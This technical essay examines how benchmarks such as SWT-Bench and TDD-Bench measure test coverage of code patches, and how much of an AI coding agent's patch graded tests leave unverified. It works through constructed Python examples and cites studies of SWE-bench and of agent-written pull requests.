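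$$\text{change coverage} = \frac{\text{number of changed lines with } n_{E+G}(l) > n_E(l)}{\text{number of changed lines with } n_E(l) + n_D(l) > 0}$$

where the numerator counts only lines that also meet the condition in the denominator.

Coverage.py finds executable lines by analyzing the code, so it can report lines that could run but never did. SWT-Bench counts a line as executable only if it ran during the existing tests or the developer's tests, so its measure excludes code that none of those tests reach, just as it excludes comments.

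Suppose, to invent a case, that a project has a function `to_kilos` with a docstring and no body, and a developer patch adds ten lines:

```python
    def to_kilos(text):
        """Turn a weight such as "2 kg" into kilograms."""
 1      text = text.strip().lower()
 2      value, unit = text.split()
 3      value = float(value)
 4      if unit == "g":
 5          value = value / 1000
 6      if unit == "lb":
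 7          value = value * 2.2
 8      if unit == "oz":
 9          value = value * 35.3
10      return value
```

The developer's only test asserts that `to_kilos("2 kg")` equals 2, and no existing test calls the function. The test runs seven of the ten lines and misses lines 5, 7 and 9, so patch coverage is 70% and the uncovered share is 30%. Two of the missed lines are wrong, because converting pounds or ounces to kilograms requires division. Under SWT-Bench's rule, only the seven lines that the test runs count as executable, so change coverage is 100% and the uncovered share is 0%.

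More testing can lower the score. If an existing test called the function with a weight in ounces, line 9 would run and enter the denominator. The developer's test wouldn't run line 9, so its change coverage would fall to 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, although the tests together would run more of the patch.

The denominator is defensible for SWT-Bench's own purpose. It counts only lines that some known test can reach, and it would be a little harsh to mark a model down when its tests miss a line that the developer's tests missed too. (Mündler and colleagues left out of the coverage analysis the 1% of cases in which no test ran any changed line.) But this denominator can't be used to measure how much of a patch a passing grade leaves unverified. If an evaluator defined an agent's executable lines as those the graded tests ran, the uncovered share would be 0% for every patch, however much untested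 code the agent had added.

*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to eight programming languages and 1,963 tasks in September 2026. It kept the definition's formula and its test of what is executable.

### TDD-Bench divides by every changed line

TDD stands for test-driven development, the practice of writing the tests before the code. Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, built their benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and defined a measure they call adequacy. If $D$ is the set of lines the developer deleted and $A$ the set of lines the developer added, then

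$$\text{adequacy} = \frac{|\text{lines of } D \text{ run on the old code}| + |\text{lines of } A \text{ run on the new code}|}{|D| + |A|}$$

Like SWT-Bench, TDD-Bench measures the coverage of each line on the version of the code that contains it. Ahmed and colleagues first considered separate fractions for deleted and added lines, but many patches only add or only delete lines, which would leave one fraction with a zero denominator. They call SWT-Bench's method roundabout because it has to subtract the effect of other tests, whereas their harness runs only the tests under evaluation.

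The denominator includes lines that no test runs, so adequacy in the `to_kilos` example is 70%, the same as patch coverage. But the formula as printed does not exclude comments or blank lines. A coverage tool never records a comment as run, so every comment the developer added would lower the score.

| Measure applied to `to_kilos` | Lines run | Divided by | Coverage | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
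| Patch coverage | 7 | 10 executable lines | 70% | 30% |
| SWT-Bench change coverage | 7 | 7 lines that some test ran | 100% | 0% |
| TDD-Bench adequacy | 7 | 10 changed lines | 70% | 30% |
| TDD-Bench adequacy as printed, if the patch also added two comments | 7 | 12 changed lines | 58% | 42% |

I would not take the printed formula literally, because the published scores are too high for it. The developer patches change 13.2 lines on average, and the developers' tests average a score of 0.94. That leaves less than one line uncovered on a patch of average size, and real patches probably contain more comment, docstring and blank lines than that. The harness probably removes these lines somewhere, but this is worth checking before reusing the formula.

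The benchmark's overall score, tddScore, is the average adequacy across all tasks, multiplied by 100, with a task counted as 0 if its tests don't go from failing to passing. Coverage has little influence on the result. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Ahmed and colleagues' test generator wrote fail-to-pass tests for 23.6% of tasks and had a tddScore of 22.6, so incomplete coverage lowered the score by one point. The benchmark's Java successor uses the fail-to-pass rate as its primary metric (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, 2026).

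### The developers' tests as a baseline

On TDD-Bench Verified's 449 tasks, the developers' own tests score 0.94 for coverage, meaning they ran nearly all of the lines the developers changed to fix the issues.

Part of this is selection. Ahmed and colleagues started with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and dropped 7 because they couldn't recreate the software environment. They then ran the developers' tests on the rest and dropped another 44, in which the tests either did not go from failing to passing or ran none of the lines in the developer patch. A task with either fault has a tddScore of zero. Putting the 44 back would therefore lower the developers' score to

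$$0.94 \times \frac{449}{493} \approx 0.86$$

Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many of the 44 tasks had each fault, so the effect on coverage alone is unclear. If the tests ran no changed lines in any of the 44, average coverage would also be 0.86. If the only fault was that no test went from failing to passing, coverage could be as high as 0.95. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that the coverage package can fail because of permissions, versions or configuration, so a recorded coverage of zero can be an error.

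TDD-Bench reports that its coverage tool's output was unreliable for sympy, so it removes coverage from the score for all 67 sympy tasks. If the developers' tests score 1 on each of those tasks, they average about 0.93 on the other 382. The correction is small, but an evaluator who runs a coverage tool across SWE-bench without checking sympy by hand could get unreliable figures for 15% of these tasks.

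TDD-Bench runs only the tests that the pull request added or changed, while SWE-bench grades with the whole test files that contain them. The additional tests can raise coverage of the developer patch but not lower it, so coverage on these 449 tasks should be at least as high with SWE-bench's tests as with TDD-Bench's.

SWT-Bench gives a much lower figure than TDD-Bench for developers' tests, 72.0% on its 276 Lite tasks. SWT-Bench leaves out lines that TDD-Bench includes, which should make its figure higher, so the denominator can't explain the gap. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain some of it, but the rule about rising counts looks more important.

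SWT-Bench's denominator includes only lines that some test ran, so the 72.0% is no evidence that developers left the rest of their changes untested. A line can count as uncovered because the existing tests run it and the developer's new tests don't. It can also count as uncovered when the new tests do run it, if they don't increase the number of times it runs. In 28% of cases, the developer modified an existing test function instead of only adding new ones. If the harness runs the modified test in place of the old one, and both run a line once, the count doesn't rise. It also doesn't rise for lines that run once when Python loads a file, such as a function's `def` line, if the existing tests already load that file.

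The 0.94 baseline is the better guide of the two to how much of a developer's patch its tests run. However, the sample is favourable because every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request with a fail-to-pass test, while developers in ordinary projects merge many changes without one.

### Why fail-to-pass tests run most of the patch

Ahmed and colleagues also measured the coverage of model-written tests, using three models with two ways of generating tests. Tests that went from failing to passing (fail-to-pass tests) had average coverage between 0.91 and 0.97, and the rest had averages between 0.49 and 0.59. The paper's text gives the top of the fail-to-pass range as 0.95, but its table has 0.96 and 0.97. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Otter*, found much the same with a later test generator, and SWT-Bench's measure shows a similar split, with lower coverage for both groups.

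| Benchmark and source | Generated tests that reproduced the issue | Other generated tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDD-Bench Verified, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | 91–97% | 49–59% | 94% |
| TDD-Bench Verified, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) | 93–94% | 60–64% | 93–96% |
| SWT-Bench Lite, Mündler and colleagues | 35–77% | 7–23% | 72% |
| Multi-SWT-Bench Lite, Kusama and colleagues | 39–59% | 9–37% | not given |

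The models in the first three rows date from 2024 or earlier. The best result in the last row comes from the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, which reproduced 65.3% of the issues. Its successful tests covered 58.9% of the executable changed lines. Without a figure for developers' tests on the same tasks, it is unclear whether this coverage is poor or close to the most one could expect under this formula.

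Fail-to-pass tests have high coverage largely because of how they are defined. The developer patch is the only difference between the two versions of the code, so a test that runs none of the changed lines will normally get the same result on both. A fail-to-pass test therefore has to run at least one changed line. Most patches here are small, and their lines probably sit close together, so a test that runs one changed line tends to run most of the others.

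The other tests don't have to run the patched code. Of the GPT-4o-generated tests, 392 failed on the original code, and 286 of those still failed after the fix. A test may crash on a bad import before it reaches the relevant function, or it may test something unrelated to the issue.

Even so, 35% of the unsuccessful GPT-4o tests had perfect coverage. Those tests ran every changed line but didn't distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. Some may have asserted the wrong answer, and others too little. Coverage averaged 0.52 across all the unsuccessful tests, so the other 65% ran only about a quarter of the changed lines on average. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using coverage only to discard candidates, since a test with low coverage is unlikely to be fail-to-pass.

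A fail-to-pass test can also leave a good part of the patch unrun. In one issue, the web framework Django treated fields inherited from the same abstract model as equal, even when they belonged to different models. GPT-4o wrote a test that compares two such fields for equality. The developer's test also checks their order, using "less than". Both tests go from failing to passing, but GPT-4o's test has coverage of 0.71 and the developer's has 0.96. A patch that fixed equality but got the ordering wrong could pass GPT-4o's test.

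In principle, the coverage could be far lower. A Java test that refers to a class that doesn't exist yet breaks the build, and the Java benchmark counts a failed build as a failed test. Once the patch adds the class, the test can pass without running most of the class's code, and it would still count fully toward the fail-to-pass rate.

Ahmed and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in coverage, at a 99% confidence level, between the models' fail-to-pass tests and the developers' tests on the same tasks. At the more common 95% level, five of the six comparisons would be significant, with the developers' tests covering more each time. But the gaps are only 2 to 4 percentage points, so for small patches a model-written fail-to-pass test runs nearly as much of the change as a human-written one.

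### Why the baseline does not carry over to an agent's patch

The 0.94 is the coverage of the developer's own patch by the SWE-bench tests that came with it, so it doesn't imply that those tests run about 94% of an agent's patch. The developer knew which lines had changed when writing the tests, or changed the lines until the tests passed. An agent solves the same issue without seeing those tests, and its lines may be in other functions, handle other cases or add features nobody requested.

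In the parcel example, the test ran all of the developer's one-line patch but only three of the four lines the agent changed.

On a larger patch, the drop can be steeper. Suppose a developer's patch adds 13 lines and the tests run 94% of them, or about 12. An agent writes the same 13 lines plus a 10-line fallback that no test triggers. Coverage falls to 12 out of 23 lines, about 52%, with no change to the tests or the quality of the fix. An agent that finds a shorter fix could have 100% coverage.

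The baseline still helps interpret an agent's coverage figure. The graded tests usually run nearly all of the developer's patch, so if much of an agent's patch is uncovered, the uncovered part is more likely code that the agent wrote and the developer didn't.

An average over 449 tasks doesn't show the coverage on any one task, so an evaluator still has to measure coverage of the developer's patch on the same task, with the same tests and the same rule for which lines count as executable.

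## Measuring one agent patch on a SWE-bench-style task, step by step

An evaluator can measure an agent's patch coverage with the benchmark's existing tests. The tests have to run twice under a coverage tool, once on the agent's version of the code and once on the original, because the lines the agent deleted exist only in the original.

### The procedure

```
base = the repository as the agent received it
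A, D = the lines the agent's patch adds to base, and the lines it deletes
remove from A and D all lines in test, documentation and configuration files

new = base + the agent's patch + the benchmark's test files
old = base + the benchmark's test files

A* = the lines of A that a parser finds executable in new
D* = the lines of D that a parser finds executable in old

for version in (new, old):
    erase earlier coverage data
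    run the graded tests and record
        R(version, t) = the lines that run during test t
        L(version)    = the lines that run outside any test, e.g. while files load
```

The executable added lines fall into four groups:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F &= A^* \cap \bigcup_{t \,\in\, \text{fail-to-pass}} R(\text{new}, t) \\
P &= \Big(A^* \cap \bigcup_{t \,\in\, \text{pass-to-pass}} R(\text{new}, t)\Big) \setminus F \\
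I &= \big(A^* \cap L(\text{new})\big) \setminus (F \cup P) \\
U &= A^* \setminus (F \cup P \cup I)
\end{aligned}
$$

$F$ contains the lines that at least one fail-to-pass test runs, and $P$ the lines that only pass-to-pass tests run. $I$ contains lines that run only outside the tests, and $U$ the uncovered lines. Among the deleted lines, the group of interest is the lines that never ran on the original code:

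$$V = D^* \setminus \Big(L(\text{old}) \cup \bigcup_{t \,\in\, \text{graded}} R(\text{old}, t)\Big)$$

This gives two fractions:

$$\text{uncovered share} = \frac{|U|}{|A^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{combined share} = \frac{|U| + |V|}{|A^*| + |D^*|}$$

The count excludes both test files and configuration files. The agent's test files are also removed from the repository because the benchmark's tests have to replace them. The agent's versions of configuration files stay in the repository because the agent may have changed a setting that its code needs in order to run.

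The evaluator can find the added lines in the patched files from Git's list of changes, which groups edits into blocks. Each block's header gives the line number where the block starts in the old file and in the new one. Counting the new file's lines from there gives each added line the same number that the coverage tool uses. If a statement spans several lines, the tool may record it under its first line only. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which writes stronger tests for SWE-bench, maps a change anywhere in such a statement to the statement's first line.

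A parser has to identify the executable lines without running the code, because SWT-Bench's rule of counting only lines that some test ran would leave $U$ empty. The list that Coverage.py compiles for its own reports is sufficient.

Separating $F$ from $P$ requires a record of which test ran which line. Coverage.py's *Measurement contexts* describes a setting, `dynamic_context = test_function`, that starts a new record for every function whose name begins with "test". Code that runs before or between these functions goes into a record with an empty name, which is $L$ in the pseudocode. The pytest plug-in pytest-cov has a similar option. According to pytest-cov's *Contexts*, it also labels each record as setup, run or teardown, so lines that run during a test's setup are still recorded under that test. Coverage.py's own setting would usually put these lines in $L$, because setup code tends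 to be in a function whose name doesn't begin with "test", such as `setUp`.

### A worked patch

The following example is constructed. A function turns a written length of time into minutes. The issue reports that `minutes("1h30m")` crashes and asks for it to return 90. The original code is:

```python
    def minutes(text):
        """Turn a time such as "2h" or "45m" into minutes."""
 a      if text.endswith("h"):
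 b          return int(text[:-1]) * 60
 c      if text.endswith("d"):
 d          return int(text[:-1]) * 1440
 e      return int(text[:-1])
```

The agent deletes lines a to e and writes:

```python
    def minutes(text):
        """Turn a time such as "2h" or "45m" into minutes."""
 1      total, digits = 0, ""
 2      for char in text:
 3          if char.isdigit():
 4              digits += char
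 5          elif char == "h":
 6              total += int(digits) * 60
 7              digits = ""
 8          elif char == "m":
 9              total += int(digits)
10              digits = ""
11          elif char == "d":
12              total += int(digits) * 24
13              digits = ""
14          elif char == "w":
15              total += int(digits) * 10080
16              digits = ""
            else:
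17              raise ValueError(text)
18      return total
```

The patch adds 19 lines, of which 18 are executable (`else:` compiles to nothing). The one fail-to-pass test asserts that `minutes("1h30m")` equals 90. One of the two pass-to-pass tests asserts that `minutes("45m")` equals 45, and the other that `minutes("soon")` raises a `ValueError`. All three tests pass on the agent's code, so the task counts as resolved.

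| Group | Lines | Number |
|---|---|---|
| $F$: added, run by the fail-to-pass test | 1–10, 18 | 11 |
| $P$: added, run only by pass-to-pass tests | 11, 14, 17 | 3 |
| $I$: added, run only outside the tests | none | 0 |
| $U$: added, run by no graded test | 12, 13, 15, 16 | 4 |
| Deleted, run by a graded test on the original code | a, c, e | 3 |
| $V$: deleted, run by no graded test on the original code | b, d | 2 |

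The uncovered share is 4/18, or 22%, and the combined share is 6/23, or 26%.

The 11 lines in $F$ helped produce the answer the issue asked for, but they can still be wrong for other inputs. `minutes("")` raised an error in the original code and now returns 0. That call runs only lines 1, 2 and 18, which the fail-to-pass test also runs, so no coverage figure would reveal the change.

The lines in $P$ ran only because "soon" starts with a letter that matches none of the units. The test checks that nonsense input still causes an error, and line 17 makes it pass. The test gives much less support to lines 11 and 14, because their conditions were never true and it would pass without them. Pass-to-pass tests check old behaviour, so they are generally weak evidence that the lines in $P$ do something new correctly.

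The four lines in $U$ could contain anything that compiles, and the tests would still pass. Lines 15 and 16 correctly handle weeks, which nobody requested. Line 12 is wrong because it multiplies the number of days by 24 instead of 1,440, so `minutes("3d")` now returns 72 instead of 4,320. The patch needed lines 12 and 13 because the original function handled days and the agent had to preserve that, so an evaluator who treated all four uncovered lines as over-editing would be wrong about these two.

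The deleted lines help to tell these cases apart. Line d was the old rule for days, and no graded test ran it on the original code. The pass-to-pass tests therefore didn't protect the old behavior for days, and a reviewer should compare line d with whatever replaced it. Those tests didn't protect line b, the old rule for hours, either, but the fail-to-pass test runs its replacement, line 6.

The combined share of 26% hides this because it adds two kinds of line that need different checks and counts every modified line twice. The uncovered share is the better headline number, with the deleted lines reported beside it as "2 of 5 never exercised".

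Real patches contain errors much like line 12. One SWE-bench task is to make seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values when it fits a curve to $x$ and $y$ data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately, with an added line that raises an error if the lists end up with different lengths. The benchmark's test has values missing from both lists, and the patch passed, so that line almost certainly never ran. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench, added a case with values missing only from $x$, and the patch failed with the error from that line.

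Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a sympy patch that passes the tests but tries to catch `SympifyError`, a name it never defines. Python looks up the name only when an exception occurs. They attribute the pass to the tests never running the faulty branch.

### Untested lines that look tested

A project with no tests can have moderate coverage because `def` lines run on import, according to Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help*. If an agent adds ten two-line functions that nothing calls, the ten `def` lines still run on import, so only 50% of the 20 added lines are uncovered.

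Group $I$ makes this problem visible. The formula above counts its lines as run, to agree with ordinary coverage tools, so the evaluator should also report the size of $I$. Leaving $I$ out of the fraction would give 100% in this case, which is closer to the truth. The `minutes` patch avoids the problem because it changes only the body of an existing function.

One-line conditionals are harder to catch, because the whole line counts as run even if its condition is false. The agent could have written the rule for days like this:

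```python
elif char == "d": total += int(digits) * 24; digits = ""
```

If it did the same for weeks, the patch would have 14 executable lines, and the tests would run all of them. The uncovered share would fall from 22% to zero, even though the code would still have the same bug. Branch measurement finds some of these cases because it records which line ran after which. It can't find a case like `if debug: x = 1`, where both outcomes continue to the same next line. A more reliable remedy is to format both versions so that each statement is on its own line before computing the changes.

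Comments can also remove lines from the count. By default, Coverage.py excludes any line marked `# pragma: no cover`, along with the whole block if that line opens one. With this comment on lines 11 and 14, six lines of the `minutes` patch would no longer count, the tests would run the other 12, and the uncovered share would again be zero. An agent might add such a comment innocently, out of a habit learned from human code. Projects can also have exclusion patterns in their settings, such as one for lines that raise `NotImplementedError`. Coverage.py applies exclusions only when it writes a report, and its raw data records whether the excluded lines ran. An evaluator can therefore still count them by comparing the raw data with a list of all executable lines.

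A new file that nothing imports can be missing from the coverage report. In the forum thread *Coverage.py 100% but unused python files not detected*, a team with 100% coverage discovered that some of its files had never been loaded. Coverage.py reports such files only if its `source` option covers their location, and even then only if it could import them. If the agent had also added an unused file with 50 executable lines, the correct uncovered share would be 54/68, or 79%, but a report without the file would still give 22%. The procedure avoids this error because it starts from the patch and parses every file the agent changed.

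### Tested lines that look untested

Some tests start a second program and check its output, but Coverage.py doesn't measure that program without extra configuration. Django, one of the projects SWE-bench uses, had this problem. Its tests exercise its command-line tools well, but Walls's ticket *Calculate coverage on subprocesses such as django-admin commands* notes that the coverage report showed only 12% for `django/core/management/templates.py`. An agent's patch to that file could look almost untested. The usual remedy, described in Coverage.py's *Managing processes*, is to set `patch = subprocess`, keep separate data for each process, and combine the data at the end.

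Coverage.py can't write its data file if the system kills the process outright or the program calls `os._exit`, and the result looks the same as if no line had run. Harnesses often kill tests that exceed a time limit. Running under a coverage tool makes tests slower, so it can push a test past that limit and lose the coverage data. The evaluator should check that every graded test has the same outcome with and without the tool.

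Another possible cause is code that replaces the trace function, the Python hook that Coverage.py uses in most setups to track which lines run. Coverage.py's *Command line usage* lists a warning for this, which is worth searching for in the logs.

You can also check a suspicious line directly by replacing it with a command that writes a marker to a file and running the tests again. If the marker appears, the line ran and the coverage data was wrong. Raising an error instead is less reliable, because the surrounding code might catch it.

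Coverage.py can't report missing lines for a module that has no Python source file. Parts of scikit-learn, for example, are written in Cython, a language that compiles to C, so Coverage.py finds no executable lines in a patch to those parts. The evaluator should list changed lines in compiled code as unmeasured, because counting them as 0% or 100% covered would be a guess.

### Old versions of Python

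SWE-bench tasks need the Python versions their projects used at the time. Wang and colleagues found that only 14.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could run on Python 3.10 or later. Coverage.py dropped support for Python 3.9 in October 2025, so current releases won't work in about 85% of the tasks. An older release is enough for most purposes, because per-test recording has existed since version 5.0. But the `patch = subprocess` setting arrived in version 7.10, after Coverage.py had dropped Python 3.8. For tasks on Python 3.8 or earlier, the evaluator has to set up subprocess measurement by hand.

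The same Python version should collect the data and produce the report. Up to version 3.7, Python reported only the decorator (a line starting with `@` above a function) as executed, and from 3.8 it reports the `def` line as well. Using a version from each group can make a definition look as if it never ran.

Newer benchmarks have a different version problem because, on Python 3.14 and later, Coverage.py defaults to a faster measurement method that can't record which lines each test ran. Since version 7.11.1, Coverage.py has switched to a slower method when the user requests per-test records.

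### Moved and re-indented code

If an agent moves a 30-line function to another file, Git lists 30 deletions and 30 additions. The uncovered share then depends mostly on how well the project already tested that function, which has little to do with the agent's work. Matching deleted lines with identical added lines identifies moved code so that it can be reported separately. It shouldn't be ignored completely, because a moved function can break if it relied on something in its old file.

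Re-indentation has a similar effect. Suppose an agent wraps 20 old, well-tested lines in a `try` block and adds a two-line handler that no test triggers. Git counts 23 added lines, because the indentation of the old ones changed, and the uncovered share is 2/23, or 9%. If Git ignores changes in spacing, only three lines are new and the share is 67%. The larger figure better reflects how much of the agent's own code is untested. However, indentation has meaning in Python. If the agent had put the 20 lines under a new `if`, they might no longer run, yet Git would not list them as changed when ignoring spacing. Computing the share both ways is safer when re-indentation makes up much of a patch.

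Coverage.py stores the numbers of the lines that ran, not their text. If data from the original code is still present when the tests run on the patched code, the tool can mark a new line as run because an old line with the same number ran. The pseudocode erases the data before each run to prevent this.

### Flaky tests and tests that stop early

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. When Mündler and colleagues built SWT-Bench, they dropped 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, about 14%, because the developer's patch did not reliably pass its own tests or they could not evaluate it without errors. In Django, web requests sometimes returned a server error although nobody had changed the code involved. Some sympy tests timed out.

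Coverage can vary between runs even when the test outcome doesn't, as Marinescu and colleagues found in Redis. Running the graded tests several times shows which changed lines have varying coverage. A line that ran in three runs out of five doesn't belong in $U$, but calling it covered would overstate its coverage, so it needs a separate mention.

Failing tests cause a more systematic error. A test normally stops at its first failed assertion or unexpected exception, so the lines it would have reached afterwards look untested. If an agent's code crashes on import, nearly every line in its functions looks untested. The uncovered share is therefore most useful for resolved tasks, where all graded tests ran to the end. For unresolved tasks, it combines lines that no test would have reached with lines that interrupted tests would have reached.

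This problem is unavoidable in the run on the original code, because fail-to-pass tests fail there by definition. In the example, the test for `"1h30m"` crashes on line e, the last line it would have run in the function, so the count of deleted lines is unaffected. In a longer function, the crash could stop later lines from running, which would make $V$ too large.

### Why the figure must name its tests

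Naming the tests is especially important for SWE-bench because it runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. A line that those tests never execute may have a good test in another file.

Suppose the project with the `minutes` function also has a file of tests for its holiday calendar, which the pull request didn't touch. One of these tests asserts that `minutes("3d")` equals 4,320. The same patch then has three different uncovered shares:

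| Tests run | Uncovered lines | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass tests only | 11–17 | 7/18 = 39% |
| Graded tests | 12, 13, 15, 16 | 4/18 = 22% |
| Full test suite | 15, 16 | 2/18 = 11% |

The calendar test also fails because the agent's code returns 72. A benchmark that never runs this test counts the task as resolved, but the project's continuous integration would have rejected the patch.

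Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified from three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) and ran all the test files in each repository. A patch counted as incorrect if it failed a test that the developer's patch passed. They ran each such test 20 times with the developer's patch to remove flaky ones, and ignored tests that only check coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

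| Agent | Passing patches | Failed another developer test | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

The average is 7.8% of the patches that had already passed, though the paper's abstract calls it a share of "all patches". Measured against all 500 tasks, the average loss is 4.5 percentage points. The agents are about two years old, so the rate for current ones could be quite different.

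The 7.8% is also a share of patches, and doesn't measure how many changed lines the graded tests missed. A graded test may have run the faulty line with an input that didn't trigger the fault. In one of CodeStory's failures, the agent had to make Django encode session data in an older format. The patch passed the graded tests, but a test in another file failed because Django's existing function for decoding that format couldn't read the result. The graded tests could well have run every line of the new encoder.

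Even the full suite misses many faults. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write tests that behave differently on the agent's patch and the developer's, and found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be certainly incorrect. For most of the others, the issue was too vague to judge the patch. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 had passed every developer test in the repository. In 8 of the 22, the fault was in a behaviour change that the developer's patch didn't make, like the rule for weeks in the example.

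### Matching tests to their names

The list of graded tests can be wrong. SWE-bench's harness reads test results from a log, using a small pattern-matching parser for each project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that these parsers often misread test names. In one Django task, the log printed a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a pass-to-pass test instead of the real name, `test_immutable_content_type`. In another Django task, it misread 55 pass-to-pass tests.

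A better parser changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. With the corrected lists, 79 patches that had passed on Verified and 64 that had passed on Lite turned out to be wrong. The patches came from the dozens of agents on the public leaderboards in December 2024.

The faulty names affect coverage when an evaluator sorts lines into $F$ and $P$. Coverage.py labels its records with the name of the test function, and no function is called "Regression for #9362". If `test_immutable_content_type` is the only test that runs a line, a script that looks for exact matches will put that line in $U$. The evaluator should therefore list every graded test without a matching record, and every record without a matching graded test, before computing anything. Some unmatched records are legitimate because the harness runs whole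 test files, which can contain ungraded tests that fail both before and after the developer's patch.

### Two figures for each patch

The most informative report gives the uncovered share of the patch for both the graded tests and the full suite. The first figure shows how much of the patch the benchmark leaves unverified, and the second shows how much would remain unverified after the project's own checks. For the `minutes` patch, the entry could read "22% uncovered by the graded tests (4 of 18 lines), 11% by the full suite (2 of 18), one additional test failed".

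The full suite should include the benchmark's test files but leave out any tests the agent wrote. The agent's tests can run every line of the patch and still reflect its misunderstanding, such as by asserting that `minutes("3d")` equals 72. The evaluator should compare any failures with the results for the developer's patch, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because old repositories often have tests that fail for unrelated reasons. If the suite is too slow to finish, as can happen with sympy, the evaluator can run only the test files that import the changed modules and report which files those were.

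## How well tests cover agents' pull requests in real projects

When an agent works on a real project instead of a benchmark task, the project's whole test suite usually runs on the agent's patch, and any tests the agent writes become part of that suite. Both should raise patch coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agents' code the tests ran.

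Dipongkor and colleagues started with 4,882 GitHub pull requests from the AIDev dataset, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI's Codex, which produced most of the dataset, and Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. For the coverage measurements, the researchers used only merged pull requests from projects that had at least ten by agents and whose tests they could get running. That left 213 Java pull requests from 10 projects and 1,664 Python pull requests from 34.

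For each pull request, the researchers ran the full test suite on the patched code and computed ordinary patch coverage, which they call diff coverage. If the agent had also changed test files, they undid those changes and ran the suite again. The second run shows what the project's existing tests cover, and the difference between the two runs is the coverage gained from the agent's tests.

### What existing tests run

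| Coverage by existing tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed executable lines that ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Coverage of the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Changed files with every changed line run | 50.2% | 24.5% |
| Changed files with no changed line run | 18.5% | 54.2% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing tests are almost no evidence that those changes work. In both languages, coverage tended to be close to 0% or 100%, so few pull requests were near the average.

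Existing tests cover new features least, as expected for tests written before the feature. Among pull requests that also changed tests, existing tests covered an average of 39.7% of a Java feature and 74.8% of a Java bug fix. In Python, the averages were 18.3% for features and 36.4% for bug fixes.

### What the agents' own tests add

Agents changed test files in 49.6% of the 4,387 pull requests that changed other code. Dipongkor and colleagues could measure the effect in 64 Java and 605 Python pull requests:

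| Pull requests with test changes | Number | Coverage without the agent's tests | Coverage with them | Gain in points | Share with any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, all | 64 | 70.5% | 86.1% | 15.6 | 35.9% |
| Java, features | 17 | 39.7% | 87.0% | 47.3 | 82.4% |
| Java, bug fixes | 29 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 5.0 | 27.6% |
| Python, all | 605 | 24.8% | 34.5% | 9.6 | 22.5% |
| Python, features | 364 | 18.3% | 31.3% | 13.0 | 27.2% |
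| Python, bug fixes | 141 | 36.4% | 42.9% | 6.6 | 17.7% |

The average gains of 15.6 and 9.6 points come from a minority of pull requests. If coverage didn't change in the others, then in both languages the pull requests that improved gained about 43 points on average.

Coverage improved in 23 of the 37 Java pull requests where it could, a higher share than the 35.9% for all 64. In the other 27, existing tests already ran every changed line. (The paper gives this group as 42.2%, which only works out as a share of all 64, not of the 41 without a gain.) Across those 41, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31.

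In Python, 469 pull requests didn't raise the coverage of the agent's own lines, and only 8% of these were already fully covered. In about 351 of them (74.8%), the agent added at least one new test. These make up 58% of all the Python pull requests with test changes, so a reviewer who sees new tests in a Python pull request can't assume that they run the new code.

Dipongkor and colleagues say they don't know why this happens. A new test may run only lines that older tests already ran, which could add a useful check without adding coverage. That can't explain most cases if, as in the Python sample as a whole, existing tests usually ran none of the changed lines. The test may also replace the new code with a stand-in, or start it as a separate program that the coverage tool doesn't follow. Or the test may have crashed during the measurement because a package or password was missing. They don't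 report how many tests passed, so we can't tell how many of the 351 had tests for the wrong code and how many had reasonable tests that failed to run.

The measured gains can also be too high. Undoing an agent's test changes restores the old tests, which may call a function in a way the patch no longer allows. Such a test fails early, so some lines look uncovered, and covering them again with the agent's updated test counts as a gain. Undoing the changes also restores tests the agent deleted, so the measured gain can be negative. It averaged −2.2 points in the 36 Python pull requests labelled as test work, though this wasn't statistically significant.

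### Which kinds of line go untested

Dipongkor and colleagues grouped the added lines by type of statement. Tests missed error handling most consistently, including 86.0% of try-catch lines in Java and 81.0% in Python. The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, which might come from a few pull requests. The figures for lines that raise an error are slightly better evidence. Tests missed 67.5% of 80 such lines in Java and 82.3% of 536 in Python.

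To run an error handler, a test has to make something go wrong, for instance by supplying a corrupt file or simulating a lost connection. Tests missed only 13.3% of `if` lines in Java, so they usually reached the program's check for a problem, but they rarely triggered the problem itself. Similarly, the parcel function's test ran `if express:` but never the line below it.

The try-catch category is narrower than its name suggests because each line was labelled by the innermost construct that contains it. A logging call inside an error handler, for example, probably counts as a method call. That may be part of the reason tests missed 36.7% of method calls in Java but only 16.1% of assignments.

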